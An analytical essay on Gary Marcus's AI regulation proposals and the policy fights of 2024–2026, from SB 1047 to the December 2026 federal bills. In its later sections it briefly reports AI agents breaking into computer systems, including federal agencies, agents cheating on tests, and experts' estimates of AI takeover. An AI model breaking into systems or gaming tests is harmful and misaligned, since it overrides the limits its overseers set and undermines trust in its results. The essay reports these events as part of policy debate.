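Marcus tried to keep his list of policies short, but told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that he had ended up with "11 or something like that". The DataEthics.eu review, *Gary Marcus' New Book "Taming Silicon Valley"* (2024), gives all eleven headings. The publisher's description, reproduced by his speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, puts the number at only eight. That number probably dates from an earlier plan, since the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists a chapter titled "Eight things we should insist on".

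| Demand | What Marcus wants |
|---|---|
| Data rights | Companies get permission from creators before training on their work, and pay them. |
| Privacy | The law protects personal data, including what people confide to chatbots. |
| Transparency | Companies disclose what they trained a model on and how it works. |
| Liability | Companies bear the cost of serious harm that their products cause. |
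| AI literacy | The public learns what these systems can and cannot do. |
| Independent oversight | Scientists from outside the industry help to judge whether systems are safe. |
| Layered oversight | Separate checks apply at different stages of a product's life. |
| Incentives for good AI | Tax rules reward companies for AI that benefits society. |
| Agile governance and an AI agency | A federal agency with expert staff responds to new products faster than Congress can. |
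| International governance | Countries agree on a legally binding AI treaty. |
| Research into trustworthy AI | Government pays for alternatives to LLMs that may be easier to control. |

In its starred review of *Taming Silicon Valley*, Kirkus Reviews found the case for public pressure convincing but thought some of the other proposals "more hopeful than realistic". The Los Angeles Review of Books, as quoted by Penguin Random House, recommended the book to readers "unfamiliar with the main concerns about generative AI". That recommendation treats it as a good introduction, which is fair for a short book that covers eleven policies.

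None of the eleven headings concerns campaign money or lobbying, which is odd because Marcus says that campaign contributions keep governments from pushing back. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, want Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires and would bar members of Congress from trading stocks.

### Data rights

Marcus had set out detailed proposals on data rights in his written replies to the Senate in June 2023. Under them, companies could use copyrighted work only if its owner opted in, and they would have to buy a licence to train on it. After a grace period of perhaps three years, any system that could not identify the sources of a given work and pay their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Government inspectors could ask whether a particular artwork was in a training set, and the companies would pay for the audits.

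The opt-in rule is much easier to satisfy than the three-year deadline. A company can buy a licence before training without knowing which works will later shape an answer, but it would have to know this to meet the deadline. Marcus told Hendrix that this is difficult because training breaks the material into small pieces, which the model later assembles into statistically likely combinations without a record of where they came from. Marcus and the artist Reid Southen found that an image generator would produce Mario, the Nintendo character, when asked for an Italian plumber. Most users would recognise Mario, but they might not recognise a little-known photographer's picture, and the photographer could sue them for using it.

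If Congress had adopted the plan in June 2023, the grace period would have ended in mid-2026. A company whose models still could not trace their sources would then have lost access even to work it had licensed. Marcus meant the deadline to encourage more transparent software, but it could only do so if engineers could invent that software in time. The opt-in rule needs no new technology and would still get many creators paid.

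Rosen disputed the premise, arguing that chatbots, with rare exceptions, produce new works in the style of existing ones, much as human authors draw on their predecessors. If so, an opt-in rule would make AI companies ask for permission that a human reader does not need. Marcus answered that legislators wrote copyright law before machines could take in human work at such speed, and that whether to pay artists is "ultimately a moral choice". The two men mainly disagree about whether scale matters morally, so a finding that models rarely copy would not settle their dispute.

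Jewell, a critic on the left, argued in *Book Commentary*, a review for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, that regulation of this kind would protect the wrong people and further disenfranchise ordinary people. In his view, intellectual property law already benefits the few and powerful, while everyone else gets by with piracy, free media and open-source code. A fair system, he argued, would give everyone the education to use code, real access to training data and a say in how companies obtain it.

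Jewell's charge is partly right about the opt-in rule, because large publishers have lawyers to negotiate for them and Google can afford licence fees that would bankrupt a start-up. The charge is weaker against audits and liability, which would mostly help people who cannot investigate a company themselves. Jewell also thought the public was too apathetic for Marcus's campaign to work, and asked how often anyone had mentioned AI's dangers in the 2024 presidential race. In the October 2026 survey, 84% of voters said AI threatens American workers, so apathy is no longer much of an obstacle.

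### Oversight in layers

Marcus models layered oversight on commercial aviation. He told the Seattle audience that people are much safer in an airliner than in their own cars because separate rules cover how companies design, test and maintain aircraft and how officials investigate accidents. When investigators trace a crash to its cause, regulators can change the rules for every aircraft. For AI, he wants the approval and audits he proposed in his 2023 plan for a national agency, as well as liability for serious harm.

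The comparison works less well for harms that, unlike plane crashes, can go unnoticed. A job applicant rejected because of an LLM's bias may never learn that an LLM read the application. Marcus complained that there was no way to audit how common such bias was. An AI regulator would therefore have to find many of these harms before it could investigate them, which would require access to company records.

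He uses medicines to explain why the layers need an expert agency. He told Hendrix that nobody would want senators to review trial data to decide whether the weight-loss drug Wegovy is safe, and that Congress is no better placed to judge each new model. In The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, he answered the objection that regulation stifles innovation by saying that the FDA's existence has not made drug companies give up. Their example shows that an industry can survive strict approval, but approval may still be expensive, and high costs tend to favour large companies, the ones Marcus most wants to restrain.

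### Who would stop the companies from capturing the agency?

If technology companies are as good at swaying governments as Marcus says, they could presumably sway an AI agency too. He warned of this early, writing "Beware the nightmare: regulatory capture" on a slide for his May 2023 talk, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office has published. His main safeguard is to include independent scientists. When officials meet company leaders without them, he said in Seattle, the result is "the big companies regulating themselves". But ten of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named academic capture as a channel of industry influence, so the scientists would also need funding that does not come from the companies.

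Rosen thought Marcus had misread what the companies want. He argued that the AI giants mostly seek regulation, because it locks in their lead over smaller competitors. He preferred standards set by industry associations with members of varied size, which he believed could make independent and enforceable rules. But the members would write the rules that bind them, so the associations would be captured from the start. Competitors who agree on limits may also face antitrust problems. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI chief executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law.

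At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley told Marcus that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested that Congress instead create a federal right to sue, individually or in class actions, for anyone harmed by generative AI, for example through medical or election misinformation. Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would.

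Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he added that the law had gaps. Nobody knew how copyright applied to AI, or whether Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post, also covered chatbots. Congress could close some of those gaps in the same statute that created the right to sue. Hawley also had a good answer on speed, since the threat of a hundred-billion-dollar lawsuit affects a company long before any verdict. The better argument against relying on lawsuits is that some harms, such as a flood of election misinformation, have no obvious plaintiff, and others could cost more than any company could pay. Neither man's point about courts explained how an agency would avoid capture.

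The dispute returned on 17 September 2026, after the investor David Sacks shared an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, another technology investor, called for liability and attacked regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but wrote that this was no argument against regulating them. He pointed out that aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services are also subject to government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability. By then Hawley supported regulation as well as lawsuits.

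This answers Sacks and Lonsdale, because regulation and liability can coexist. Marcus went too far when he added that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation, since people can sue over some harms under existing law. But regulation makes lawsuits easier to win, because a company that has broken a clear safety rule will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

It does not answer the point about capture, since an agency can serve its industry while the courts stay open. Aviation is a mixed example. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did, and Boeing later paid large sums to victims' families. Other authorities and the courts could still act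 after the regulator's deadly failure, which is the best argument for layers of oversight that answer to different people, and a stronger one than Marcus makes.

The courts can serve as a backstop only if an agency's approval does not protect a company from being sued. FDA approval does protect the makers of some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts, or overrides, many state-law claims over devices the FDA approved before sale. An AI agency modeled on the FDA could give companies the same protection, which would give them even more reason to capture the agency. Congress could prevent this by writing into the law that approval is no defence in court.

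## Bills and halts: SB 1047, the 2026 ban bill, the boycott and the recall

Less than three weeks before *Taming Silicon Valley* came out, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which met several of the book's demands. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models test them, hire outside auditors and answer in court for catastrophes. Marcus backed it with reservations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, Marcus was asking for far more drastic measures, though he opposed the most drastic bill in Congress.

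### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

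The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other similarly serious harms counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

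Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol with any trade secrets removed. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 an independent auditor would check each developer every year. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, including cases where a model raised the risk of critical harm by acting without a user's request.

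The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, those limits are about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could add damages and order a developer to change its conduct. The bill also set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations. Members could have no financial interest in the companies the board regulated, which was a useful protection against regulatory capture, although one seat was for someone from the AI industry.

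### Why Marcus backed a weakened bill

The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research bodies, called the requirements technically infeasible and predicted that they would chill innovation, according to objections the industry group Chamber of Progress collected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Anthropic said it could not support the bill without amendments, and Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position.

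Wiener accepted amendments to the bill in August 2024. Marcus wrote in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that they broke his heart, and he quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what had been lost. Developers would no longer certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury, and they had to take only "reasonable care" to prevent harm, while an earlier version had required "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Marcus concluded that the state could basically use the law only after something really bad had happened.

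He overstated this last point. The final text let the attorney general seek a court order over a violation, and it allowed fines for an imminent threat as well as for actual harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also described liability for "imminent threats to public safety". But a prosecutor would have had to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, in a field with few settled practices. Marcus was right that rich companies could contest that for years.

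He supported the bill anyway, mainly as a deterrent and a precedent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that developers probably already owed a duty of reasonable care, but that the law could not deter people who did not know it applied to them. Marcus thought the bill would be worthwhile even if the state never penalized anyone under it, because it would make companies think about their safety procedures. He also valued its protection for whistleblowers. Above all, he feared that a defeat would convince everyone that Big Tech always wins. Marcus came close to calling the bill's value symbolic, but Wiener told KQED that he was "not interested in passing a symbolic bill".

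Marcus also thought the bill was too narrow. He partly agreed with Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed it because it dealt with hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered that other California bills covered some of these problems. Marcus worried that legislators would pass SB 1047 and assume they had taken care of AI.

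### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that margin, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

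In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

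Marcus had reason to agree with much of this. He had argued since 2023 that the danger of an AI system depends on its reach and on what it has access to, neither of which can be judged from the cost of training. His plan for a national agency based the level of scrutiny on the number of users. Auto-GPT, which he told senators had frightened him, was cheap to build. A false accusation against one law professor, however damaging to him, would have fallen far short of a critical harm.

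Newsom's test also has a problem, because a general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer can't know at release whether a customer will ask it for recipes or for help with an attack on a power grid. For weapons and cyberattacks, the model's capability matters more, and in 2024 computing power was a rough guide to that. The bill also addressed access, since a developer's duties extended to a copy of its model combined with other software, which is how people build most AI agents. Newsom was right about cheap models, though. The state could lower the bill's threshold for the number of operations, but the bill still wouldn't have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch.

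Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" was weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a developer to have, disclose and follow a safety policy. Those duties concerned catastrophes, so they were the same whatever the model's everyday use.

### SB 53, RAISE and preemption

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had described it as "watered-down". The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500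 million in annual revenue. Newsom was evidently willing to sign a law that regulated models by size once it required less of developers.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. It creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws provide some of the transparency Marcus wants, but neither requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

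Some members of Congress wanted to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the state laws stayed in force.

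Marcus wrote in 2024 that "a messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development, an argument that supporters of preemption also make. But he wrote it in an essay urging California to pass its own bill, and he wanted federal legislation to protect people across the country. A moratorium without a federal standard would have removed the patchwork without replacing it.

### The ban he opposed

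On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison, according to a post that Marcus (2026) quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus opposed the bill the same day. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but thought a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also called the bill naive about how hard it is to measure whether a machine matches people, and warned that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He thought it focused too much on hypothetical dangers, such as an AI that plans to disempower humanity, and too little on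 current ones.

Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus liked this because a standard to meet gave companies a reason to do the safety research, whereas only an act of Congress could lift the ban.

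The two proposals are closer than Marcus made them sound. He has long maintained that nobody can guarantee how an LLM will behave, and if he is right, no developer of a more capable LLM could give high assurance of control soon. Aguirre's condition would then stop frontier development for as long as the ban did. It would also be just as unilateral if only the United States adopted it, and someone would still have to measure "generality" and "autonomy". Its advantage is that a regulator could let work resume when the evidence changed, without waiting for Congress, which Marcus has seen move slowly.

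Marcus also shifted his position by endorsing Aguirre's wording, which places a condition on development itself. In February 2023 he had wanted research to continue and only large-scale release to stop.

### The boycott

Six days later Marcus went further and called for a public boycott of generative AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had posted that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Marcus thought they might be exaggerating the risk of extinction, but he called for the boycott because he took the admission that there was no plan seriously and had also lost faith in the government.

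Marcus wanted companies to pause building, or at least deploying, what he called "incorrigible AI", which people cannot trust or align with human values. He also wanted them to stop giving it access to the internet. He saw no reason for a permanent ban and said the halt could end once the labs had fixed these problems. If they could not make LLMs reliable, he thought they should return to deterministic methods. He described the boycott as a last resort and leaned toward it because he expected nothing from Washington.

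Marcus anticipated the objection that China would carry on regardless, and replied that it was "time to make a deal with China". He also cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that labs which build something dangerous because China will build it anyway had better be very sure that it will. Thompson's argument is good, since China's government has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control. But Marcus gave no terms for a deal. Until there is one, a boycott would burden American companies much as the ban would, and he had just criticized the ban for being unilateral.

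A boycott also suits some of his aims better than others. Customers who cancel subscriptions can cost a company money and alarm its investors, which may be enough to change a policy on privacy or copyright, but they can't inspect a model or decide when it is safe. Large businesses buy AI too, and one that gives it up alone may lose work to rivals that still use it. Marcus also named no test that the companies could pass to end the boycott.

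Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. In late September Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps. Marcus said self-regulation was "not enough" for AI safety (PBS News, 2026).

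### New York's hearing

With Congress inactive, the New York City Council held its own hearing on 5 October. It lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, by the count in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The hearing followed repeated break-ins by AI agents into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies, as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

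Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Marcus, whose p(doom) is low, disagrees with them about the worst outcome but wants many of the same controls. Coxon complained, as Marcus had for years, that the labs move fast and fix things later, and that their staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully.

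Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their products already improve people's lives and that safety is a priority. None of them could say how likely the worst outcome was. SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena from the council, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to take the company to court. The council was considering ten bills. A city can set rules for its own agencies and perhaps for some local uses, but it is unlikely to control how a company in California trains or tests a model.

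### The recall

On 9 October The New York Times reported another incident, this time at Anthropic. The next day, Marcus (2026) argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them, like cars with defective brakes, until they could fix them. He wanted the Trump administration to impose the recall. He compared the administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes.

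He did not define "open-ended", but it most naturally means an agent that accepts almost any goal and chooses its own steps. Agents of this kind with internet access include personal assistants that browse, send email and buy things, and many of the agents programmers use to write and run code. A chatbot that only answers questions would stay on sale, as would an agent in a sealed test environment or a customer-service agent that can do little more than look up an order. Chatbots that search the web are harder to classify. They mostly read pages and do not act on them, but a regulator would have to decide how much a program may do before it counts as an agent.

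The car comparison also raises the question of who could order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can make carmakers recall vehicles and repair them for free. No federal agency has a comparable power written for AI models. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of dangerous consumer products, but that power is poorly suited to software that runs on a company's own servers. The White House could ask the companies to withdraw their agents, and they might well agree, since they need its goodwill. If they refused, the dispute would probably go to court. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and letting California's attorney general sue over violations.

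The disruption to users would depend on how much they had handed over to agents. Someone who uses one to book travel would lose some convenience. A firm that had rebuilt its software development or office work around agents would need people to take over at once, and might not have them. A sudden stop can itself be dangerous, so SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A recall could be less disruptive if it revoked the riskiest permissions first and let users keep agents that ask a person before they send, buy or delete anything.

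The comparison with faulty brakes is misleading because a carmaker usually knows how to repair them. Marcus himself thinks the industry has no real way to make LLMs reliable, so a recall "until they can be fixed" might never end. A recall would also treat all agents alike, although their cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests ranged from below 1% to above 60%. Developers would have more reason to improve their agents if regulators withdrew only the worst ones.

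A recall also would not get every agent off the internet. People can download open models and connect them to the web themselves. Criminals would ignore the order, while defenders would lose tools they use to find security holes. A recall would not cover agents that a lab runs only internally, because those are not on the market. It would still be useful, because the agents that most people use run on a few companies' servers, where those companies can switch them off. A narrower order, which withdrew agents that failed an outside test and restricted the rest, would keep most of that benefit and do much less harm.

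### The federal bills of December 2026

By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would create some of the missing powers. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

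These bills would create an agency, though not the cabinet-level one Marcus asked for in 2023. They differ on review before release, which he also demanded. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would use independent organizations to evaluate models but set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on outside evaluators, and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is close to the "FDA-like approval process" that GeekWire reported Marcus calling for in Seattle in 2024.

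The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before the companies released them or used them internally, so it would reach in-house agents that a market recall would not cover. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, combining regulation with liability as Marcus has urged. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. This is closer to Aguirre's wording than to the Sanders-Casar ban, because officials could adjust the limits as the evidence changed.

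All three bills concern the safety of advanced models, so Marcus's demands on data rights, privacy and AI literacy would need other laws. SAFE is the only one with a Republican backer. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, in the middle of 2028 at the earliest. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model, which a recall would need most, would take effect almost immediately.
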